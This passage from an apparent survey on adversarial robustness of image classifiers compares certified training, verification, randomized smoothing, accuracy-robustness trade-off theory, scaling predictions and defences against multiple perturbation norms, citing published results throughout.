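
The networks in the table differ in size and training data as well as in method. The seven-layer networks of Mao and colleagues differ much less in size and training data. From their results, we can sort the test images into those the network gets wrong without an attack, those it gets wrong only under attack, those on which it is proven robust, and those for which neither an attack nor a proof succeeds. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training, and TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

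| Benchmark | Training | Wrong without attack | Broken by attack | Undecided | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 0.53% | 0.50% | 98.97% | ≈0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | TAPS | 0.84% | 0.58% | 0.06% | 98.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 11.33% | 16.26% | 72.41% | ≈0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 21.18% | 11.13% | 3.28% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 21.05% | 36.47% | 42.48% | ≈0% |
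| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 45.72% | 18.26% | 0.61% | 35.41% |

The PGD-trained MNIST network is the clearest case of a missing proof. It keeps 98.97% accuracy under attack, but the verifier failed on each of the first ten images after 1,000 seconds. This is a small sample, and ten failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time if a quarter of all images were provable. Even so, most of the network's robustness clearly has no proof. The same architecture trained with TAPS is provably robust on 98.52% of the images, so the PGD-trained network may well be about as robust as its accuracy under attack suggests.

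At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, by contrast, only 0.61% of the MTL-IBP network's images are undecided, so even a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.61 percentage points. A CROWN-IBP network on RobustBench has a similarly small gap, with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy. The certified accuracy of these networks is low almost entirely because they misclassify many images without any attack, and attacks succeed on many of the others.

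On this architecture at 8/255, EDAC's accuracy under attack is about seven points higher than MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. The leaderboard record is another 31 points higher because it used a much larger network, synthetic images and a better training recipe, none of which the certified networks had. The full 38-point gap therefore overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof when everything else is equal.

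Melis and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained a certifiable student to imitate an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture. At 8/255, the student lost 5.3 points of accuracy under AutoAttack and almost 20 points of clean accuracy. Only 0.85% of its images were undecided.

It is unclear whether certified ℓ∞ training would benefit much from more data and larger networks. Synthetic images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by almost eight points at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, which is encouraging. But interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper, and larger networks take longer to verify.

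The small undecided shares also show that attacks find nearly every adversarial example in certified networks. This is only weak evidence that they do so in adversarially trained networks, which are harder to attack. On MNIST at 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that the IBP-trained network had about a third as many unstable units as the EDAC network. Fewer unstable units mean fewer kinks in the loss, which makes gradients more useful to an attacker.

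### How the result depends on the verifier

At 2/255, certified accuracy depends heavily on the verifier. Mao and colleagues certified the same networks with three methods:

| Training | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

Interval bounds alone prove the MTL-IBP network robust on very few images. Branch and bound proves robustness on over a hundred times as many with the same weights. Better verification will probably add little more, because the results of two branch-and-bound verifiers differed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

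A loose proof can understate robustness in smoothing too. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* first derives a Lipschitz constant for the diffusion classifier without smoothing its predictions. That proof can't certify a radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius was only 0.156.

### What intervals and relaxations cannot prove

The bounds themselves have limits. A network can compute the larger of two inputs as

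max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output can't exceed 1. IBP adds the largest value of b to the largest value of the ReLU and gets 2. CROWN replaces the ReLU with the line ½(a − b) + ½, so its upper bound is ½(a + b) + ½, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1.

Another network might compute the same function and have tighter bounds. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any chosen tolerance, there is a network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds on every box of inputs are within that tolerance of the function's true range. But the theorem sets no useful limit on the network's size and doesn't show that training could find it.

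But interval analysis can't prove every true property of a given network. In 2021 the same researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that intervals can't prove. This is compatible with the 2020 theorem, where the network is chosen to suit a tolerance rather than fixed in advance.

They also proved a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that radius. The regions around the points don't overlap, so a robust classifier does exist.

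Tighter relaxations have limits as well. Baader and others proved in 2024 that if a relaxation treats each ReLU separately, no ReLU network that computes max(a, b) has exact bounds on every box of inputs. Hadi Salman and others had tested how much such limits matter in practice in 2019, using more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best possible bounds of this kind for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These bounds closed little of the gap between the images that attacks broke and those that faster relaxations could certify.

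Branch and bound avoids these limits but can take exponentially long. Certified training helps by producing networks whose bounds are fairly tight. Mao and colleagues measured tightness as the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of IBP's, using a local linear approximation of the network. At small budgets the best networks had ratios near zero, because branch and bound could make up for loose intervals. Networks trained for larger budgets had much higher ratios. High ratios require strong constraints on the weights, which probably explains much of the accuracy lost at 8/255.

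### Why smoothing weakens in the ℓ∞ norm

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius. An ℓ∞ attacker who can move each of d colour values by ε can create a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 radius R therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to R/√d. For the earlier example, with a radius of 0.64 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this is

0.64 / √3072 ≈ 0.0115, or about 3/255.

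On a 224 × 224 photograph, which has 150,528 values, the same radius covers only 0.4/255.

Covering 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. If 90% of the noisy copies get the same class, certifying that radius takes noise with σ = 1.36, which is more than the full range of a colour value. For the photograph, σ would have to be 9.5, and no classifier could recognise anything under that much noise.

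Changing the kind of noise doesn't avoid this growth. Avrim Blum and others proved in 2020 that to certify an ℓ∞ radius ε, the noise in almost every colour value must have a standard deviation σ that grows in proportion to ε√d. This is because the guarantee has to hold for any base classifier, including one built to detect the perturbation. Such a classifier can average over all d values, which reduces the random error to about σ/√d but leaves the attacker's shift of ε unchanged. To hide the shift, σ must be at least comparable to ε√d.

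These theorems apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities under noise. They don't show that smoothed classifiers are vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. A proof that used more information about the network could do better.

In practice, smoothing gives much lower certified accuracy in this norm. Mao and colleagues compared their networks with adaptive randomised smoothing, a 2024 method from Saiyue Lyu and others designed for ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the smoothing method's best certified accuracy was 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, compared with 64.41% and 35.41% for MTL-IBP.

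Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 one also gives a weak guarantee. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into one colour value, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.031. Running IBP on an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 doesn't help either, because the smallest box around the ball lets every colour value range from 0 to 1.

### What kind of guarantee each method gives

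Certificates from IBP, branch and bound, and Lipschitz limits are deterministic. Each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so Cohen and colleagues call their score "approximate certified accuracy".

Hu and colleagues consider even that error rate too high for security-critical uses, and argue that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. But if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes no extra copies and only reduces the certified radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

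Smoothing has a larger problem in the choice of σ, because no single noise level suits both small and large radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each image:

1. A smoothed model predicts the best σ for the image and certifies a radius within which this choice stays the same.
2. A second smoothed model classifies the image with that σ and certifies its own radius.
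3. The smaller of the two radii is the final certificate, and its chance of error is at most the sum of the two models' error rates.

This method takes about 60% more computation at inference than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, it certified 15.6% more images than earlier variable-noise methods at a radius of 0.5, and 20.0% more at 0.75.

Each of these certificates covers a single input and a stated norm. It guarantees that the prediction won't change, but not that it is correct. Researchers can check the labels on a test set and count only correct predictions, but a user with a new image has no label to check and may receive a valid certificate for a wrong answer.

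### Computing costs

Certified training can take less time than adversarial training. Mao and colleagues count one step of IBP training as two ordinary training steps. With M attack steps, they count a step of PGD adversarial training as M + 1 ordinary steps and a step of SABR or MTL-IBP as M + 2. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, IBP training took about 3 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti, and PGD training took about 18. MTL-IBP took about 6 hours because it worked best with a single attack step.

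Most of the extra computation comes after training:

| Defence | Classifying an image | Certifying an image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | one pass | usually not feasible |
| IBP | one pass | about two more passes, or longer with branch and bound |
| MTL-IBP | one pass | 27 seconds on average at 2/255 |
| Lipschitz network | one pass | included in the same pass |
| Smoothing | typically 100 or more noisy copies | 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies |

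The average for MTL-IBP comes from about 75 hours of verification on one L4 graphics card for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

For diffusion smoothing, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, which amounts to a billion passes through both the denoiser and the classifier for the full test set. The diffusion classifier needs far more computation per image. Its 70.7% result used 10,000 noisy copies, ten classes and 1,000 diffusion steps, which multiply to 100 million network evaluations for one image. (The paper puts the total at a billion, ten times what its own formula gives.)

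Certification time matters most when a system has to certify every new input as it arrives. A Lipschitz network can do this immediately, but an MTL-IBP network usually can't, because fast interval bounds certify only 0.62% of its images at 2/255. The same bounds certify 54.22% of the plain IBP network's images, so it would be a better choice here than the MTL-IBP network.

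## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

The certified networks in the previous section misclassify many images that nobody has attacked. Adversarially trained networks misclassify fewer of these images, but they have usually still been less accurate on them than ordinary networks. Some researchers think robustness makes this loss of accuracy unavoidable, while others blame a shortage of data and imperfect training methods.

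### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

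With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label's 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. This moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses the average falls to 0.1%. The same attack moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

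No cleverer classifier can avoid the conflict. Consider an example of class +1 whose strong feature is correct. After the attack, its weak features look like those of class −1, so it has essentially the same distribution as a clean example of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Clean examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It can then be right on at most a fifth of the attacked examples that resemble them, which gives a robust accuracy of at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general,

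robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · δ,

where p is the reliability of the strong feature and δ is the clean error. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. More training data can't raise these limits, because they follow from the distribution itself.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them. They also found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when training images were plentiful.

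*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), an early survey of 18 undefended ImageNet models, also found that more accurate networks were easier to fool. On its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as the one needed at 60%. This shows that accuracy alone doesn't bring robustness, but it is weak evidence about networks trained for both.

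### Non-robust features

Whether photographs contain anything like the weak features is an empirical matter. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation:

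E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

In the example above, an attack reduces the strong feature's correlation from 0.90 to 0.84 and each weak feature's from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features are therefore useful but not robust.

To test whether CIFAR-10 has useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. Pick a target class for each training image.
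2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the image with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on the original test set.

A picture of a dog, for example, still looks like a dog but has the label "cat". When the target labels were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the untouched test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. In a second version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that had learned from the visible objects would score close to zero, but this one scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images and help to classify them.

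They also built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness but lower clean accuracy. If networks get part of their accuracy from non-robust features, a defence that removes those features should reduce their accuracy.

Later papers dispute how much this explanation covers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. Removing a bug need not reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes, and described a task with non-robust features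 in which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and robust classifier.

### The need for more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness can need many more training examples than accuracy. In its model, the two classes are clouds of points centred at θ and −θ in d dimensions. Entries of θ typically have size 1, and the noise in each input has a standard deviation σ roughly proportional to d^(1/4).

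A single training example x with label y is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier w = yx equals θ plus noise. When it classifies a new example, the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels, while the signal w·θ is about d.

An ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, as it does for any linear classifier. This sum uses absolute values, so here the noise doesn't cancel. With one training example it comes to roughly εσd, which is larger than the signal unless ε is below about 1/σ. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the attack's effect falls below the signal only when n is at least about

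ε²σ² ≈ ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can improve on this by much more than a factor of log d. For a fixed budget, a hundred times as many inputs therefore require about ten times as many examples.

The result depends on the data. In a second model, every input feature is either −1 or +1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but rounding each feature to −1 or +1 removes any small perturbation, and one example is then enough for robustness.

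Unlike Tsipras and colleagues' task, the first model allows a classifier that is both robust and accurate, and it can be learned with enough data. CIFAR-10 has behaved more like this model. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but had only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. Adding synthetic training images later raised both clean and robust accuracy. On RobustBench, the best WideResNet-70-16 trained without added images scores 85.66% on clean images and 57.61% under attack, while one trained with 50 million synthetic images scores 93.25% and 70.69%. Some trade-off may remain at higher accuracies, but the older networks were far below that level.

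### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in real datasets are close enough to force a trade-off. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from every image to the nearest training image of a different class in datasets including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

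| Dataset | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training | Budget | Training distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

The figures exclude a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. In every dataset, the smallest distance between images from different classes is at least three times the perturbation budget. Perturbations within the budget can make two images identical only if the originals are at most twice the budget apart.

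If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r. On CIFAR-10, where classes are at least 0.212 apart, an image perturbed by 0.031 stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so its label can't change. Yang and colleagues turned this rule into a function with a bounded slope near the data and concluded that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. Their theorem doesn't apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because its normal distributions overlap and leave no gap between the classes.

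The proof assumes that an input can be compared with every possible member of each class. With only the training images to compare against, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification on raw pixels, which does poorly on new CIFAR-10 images. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured the distances on finite datasets, so closer pairs may exist. Their result shows that a robust and accurate classifier is possible on the benchmarks, but not that anyone can learn one from 50,000 images.

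Their experiments support the view that learning is the obstacle. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.84% clean accuracy on training images and 83.51% on test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary training. Under attack, the gap for adversarial training was 50 points. Dropout narrowed these gaps in most cases. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. If the trade-off were intrinsic and the original network had already been at the limit, both could not have risen. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where dropout made standard adversarial training slightly less robust.

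### How much accuracy robust networks lose now

On clean images, the original network of Mądry and colleagues is 7.6 points less accurate than RobustBench's undefended baseline. The network that currently leads the leaderboard is 93.68% accurate, only 1.1 points below the baseline, and the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues is one point above it.

The comparison favours the robust networks, because the baseline is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The best undefended networks classify nearly all CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so robustness still lowers accuracy by a few points. The trade-off also appears within a single method, as strengthening the TRADES penalty lowered the clean accuracy of Wu and colleagues' transformer by two points.

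A second network can recover some of the loss. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined the class probabilities of a standard network, g, and a robust one, h:

(1 − α)·g(x) + α·h(x), with α between ½ and 1.

They convert the standard network's output to probability 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. The robust network can then change the combined prediction only if it gives another class a probability that exceeds its probability for the standard network's top class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 when α = 0.6.

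This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. When the robust network has low confidence on a clean image, the standard network's output determines the prediction. On an attacked image, the standard network is usually wrong, but the robust network's output determines the prediction if its confidence is high. Little robustness is lost, because the images on which the robust network has low confidence are mostly ones that an attack would have made it misclassify anyway. MixedNUTS also applies a three-parameter transformation to the robust network's logits to widen the confidence gap between its right and wrong predictions.

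The mixture scores 95.19% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under an attack adapted to it. Comparable robust networks on their own score about 93.3% and 71%, so mixing gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses roughly one point of robustness. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.87 points of robustness. The mixture has to run two networks on every image.

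### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Clean accuracy has nearly recovered, but accuracy under attack remains 20 points below it. Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling study to predict how much of that gap more computation could close. For a network with N weights that trains on D synthetic images of perfect quality, their fitted loss is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

The loss L combines clean and attacked performance, as in TRADES. A second fit converts it to accuracy under PGD as 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. However large N and D become, the loss can't fall below 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8% accuracy under PGD.

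Imperfect images raise this floor. For images with an FID of q, the constant becomes 0.48·(1 + q)^0.16. Their best generator has an FID of 1.65, which raises the constant to 0.56 and lowers the ceiling to about 84%. With the matching adjustment to the second term, the formula predicts 73.7% for the record network. The network's actual result was within about a point of this, so the formula fits well at the largest scale they tried.

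Progress beyond that scale would be slow. With perfect images and the best split between weights and data, the formula gives about 78% at 10²¹ operations, 86% at 10²⁵ and 89% at 10³⁰. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. This estimate extrapolates a curve about a billion times beyond the data. The ceiling is also uncertain. Another formula fitted their results about as well, but its floor of 0.52 implies a ceiling of 87%.

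The benchmark for human accuracy came from a small test. Under AutoAttack, the record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals, while GPT-4 classified only the attacked versions. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked versions. Their overall accuracy would be 90.46% if they classified the other 7,371 images correctly.

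This is the source of the estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels. Under a stricter rule, which kept an image if two of the four participants or one confident participant classified it correctly, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class that the network predicted. Leaving out the invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

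About a third of the human errors were not due to the attack, since the participants also misclassified more than a tenth of the same pictures in their original form. The attack also targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool them.

The human score is close to the predicted ceiling, but this doesn't prove that the two have the same cause. A network could in principle beat humans on this benchmark by using cues that people don't notice, since the nearest-member rule gives an attacked horse image its original label even if it now looks like a dog. However, the human test weakens the case that classes are well separated, because some pictures within 8/255 of a horse photograph look like dogs to people, even though no dog photograph in CIFAR-10 is that close.

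Later results are consistent with the predicted slow gains but don't test the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their curve only to WideResNets. Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the record without training on more images, so a better architecture can shift the curve. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models under random noise, masking and other perturbations that need no gradients. Ten times more data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and ten times more weights lowered it by 13.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues had found that weights and data should grow at about the same rate, but the two studies used different perturbations and training methods, so their results don't contradict each other. In both studies, the quality of the training data mattered as well as its quantity.

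### The shape of a network's classes

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, proposed a geometric explanation of why robustness is hard to achieve. They studied the set of inputs that a network assigns to a given class with probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from images of random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed that threshold.

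They measured how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10.

Samples from an undefended CIFAR-10 network spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class spread over about 10. A different measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Most of the network's samples look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region spread over nearly every direction passes close to every image, so an attacker needs only a small change.

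Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and the regions lay further from random starting points. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still far above that of photographs. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio was between 80 and 140 for the dog, deer and horse classes, and samples from these classes were recognisable. On ImageNet, the dimension was also lower in more robust networks.

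The correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability. None of the 18 networks was trained to have a low dimension. Adversarial training could reduce the dimension and improve robustness separately, or the dimension could fall because the network has become robust.

The way the samples were made also links the two quantities. An undefended network makes a confident prediction after a tiny change to a noise image, so its samples are still almost pure noise, which spreads evenly in all directions. A robust network needs a larger change, which gives its samples more in common and lowers the ratio. The dimension may therefore partly measure how easily changes to the input alter the network's output.

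Salvatore and colleagues demonstrate a causal link only in a toy model, where each class is a randomly placed ellipsoid. Raising the ellipsoid's dimension reduces its squared distance to a random point from about 500 to about 50. The distance is still about 7, four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows, so dimension alone doesn't explain why such small attacks succeed.

A direct test would be to train networks with a penalty on the dimension but no adversarial examples, then run AutoAttack. If robust accuracy rose, the case for a causal link would be much stronger. Measuring clean accuracy in the same experiment would help show whether robustness has to reduce it. It should not have to, because photographs occupy so few dimensions that a network could become less confident on noise without misclassifying more photographs.

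## Whether defences hold against other perturbations and in language models

In nearly all the tests so far, the attacker used the norm and budget that the defender had trained for, but a real attacker can choose others. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) attacked a ResNet-18 that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations. Its accuracy was 48.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 59.8% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but only 7.7% at an ℓ1 budget of 12.

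The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. A budget of 12 lets the attacker move twelve colour values from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 by about 1/255. A linear classifier shows why ℓ∞ training helps so little against ℓ1 attacks. The training keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, but an ℓ1 attack can use its whole budget ε on the inputs with the largest weights, which lowers the margin by up to ε·max|w_i|. A classifier that relies on a few pixels can therefore have a small sum and still be easy to fool by changing those pixels.

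### Larger budgets, spatial changes and patches

Robustness declines fairly smoothly when only the attack's perturbation budget grows. Under attacks at 8/255, Finlay and Oberman's network with PGD training at 2/255 was only about eight percentage points behind the one trained at 8/255.

Changing the kind of perturbation can lower accuracy much more. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Its accuracy was 69.7% under those attacks, 44.94% under ReColor, which shifts an image's colours, and 2.08% under StAdv, which moves pixels slightly out of position. Moving a sharp edge by a fraction of a pixel can change the pixel values along it by far more than 8/255, so a spatial change that people barely notice may lie well outside the norm ball.

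Patch attacks replace a small square of the image with any pattern, without keeping to the norm limits. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) tested 127 networks on ten patches optimised in advance on three undefended networks. Accuracy fell by 13 to 16 percentage points for three adversarially trained ResNet-50s and by 20 to 28 points for three ordinary networks. Adversarial training helped, but less than it does within the threat model it is designed for. In the detailed comparison, the most accurate network (77.4% with patches, 83.8% without) had no adversarial training but far more training data. Accuracy with patches would probably be lower for all these networks if the patches were optimised for each one.

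### Training for several norms at once

Robustness to several norms is usually measured by union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set. It can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack. The most direct training objective takes the worst perturbation across the norms:

min_θ E[ max over p ∈ {1, 2, ∞} of max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε_p of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

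This method, called MAX, runs three attacks on every image. AVG instead averages the losses from the three attacks. MSD runs a single attack, but at each iteration it tries an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ step and keeps the one that raises the loss most. SAT picks one norm at random for each batch.

Croce and Hein's method, E-AT, alternates between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and leaves out ℓ2. Linear classifiers again show why this can work. If no ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attack within budget can overcome a margin m, then max|w_i| ≤ m/ε₁ and ‖w‖₁ ≤ m/ε∞. The squared Euclidean length of w is at most the product of these two quantities, so

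‖w‖₂ ≤ m/√(ε₁ε∞),

and no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than √(ε₁ε∞) can change the prediction. With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, this radius is about 0.61, which covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For neural networks the argument is only a rule of thumb.

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) combines the MAX idea with a penalty. It attacks each image in the two norms that conflict most, usually ℓ1 and ℓ∞. If the network still classifies the ℓ∞ version correctly, the penalty pulls its prediction for the ℓ1 version towards its prediction for the ℓ∞ version, using the same KL divergence as TRADES. *RAMP* also mixes in part of the weight update from ordinary training, which helps preserve clean accuracy.

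The table shows union accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein measured the times and the results of fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained network for three passes through the data.

| Method | Seconds per pass | Union, three passes of fine-tuning | Union, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 161 | 41.0% | 40.4% |
| AVG | 479 | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 466 | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 306 | 42.6% | 43.9% |
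| E-AT | 160 | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | – | – | 44.6% |

Three passes raised union accuracy from 7.7% to over 40%. Most of the differences between methods are small. When models are trained from scratch, RAMP leads MAX by about as much as results vary between runs. On a WideResNet-70-16 pretrained with extra data, RAMP reached 53.3% and E-AT 51.6%. On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 29.1% union accuracy with RAMP and 23.4% with E-AT, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower with RAMP.

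The best method depends on the budgets. When Jiang and Singh raised the ℓ2 budget to 1.5, well above the 0.61 in the linear argument, E-AT's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and its union accuracy were both only 25.5%. Union accuracy was 35.6% for MAX, which also trains on ℓ2 attacks, and 37.1% for RAMP. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on correlations between the network's weights to RAMP and reports 37.5%.

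Progress on harder datasets is also slow. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mixture of specialised networks. It reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 35.84% for MSD.

### Regularisers against attacks nobody trained for

Multi-norm training still assumes that the defender knows which attacks to expect. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks on nine kinds of attack, including spatial and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. They divided each network's accuracy under an attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that exact attack. The best network averaged 67.76% on this measure across all 180 attacks. Every network scored at most 3.30% on its worst attack, where it was less accurate than random guessing.

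Spatial attacks were the hardest to withstand. Some of the usual ways to improve robustness did not help in the worst case. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same, and longer training lowered it. Smaller ResNets tended to do better than larger ones, perhaps because large networks fit the training attack too closely.

Norm-based training gives some protection against other kinds of perturbation. Jiang and Singh tested WideResNet-28-10s on six kinds of attack absent from training, such as artificial fog and snow. Union accuracy was 19.1% after ℓ∞ training, 24.4% with MAX and 26.1% with RAMP.

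Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tried to improve on this with a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits:

λ · max over x′ ∈ C(x) of ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂,

where C(x) is the set of images the training attack allows. They call it adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), although it works with any attack. It resembles TRADES, with distance between logits in place of the KL divergence. They proved that the difference in a network's average loss under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the logit distances the two attacks can cause, plus a sampling error. Training lowers only the distance for the known attack, so the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness to a new one. The penalty helps only if the network also becomes less sensitive to changes it hasn't seen.

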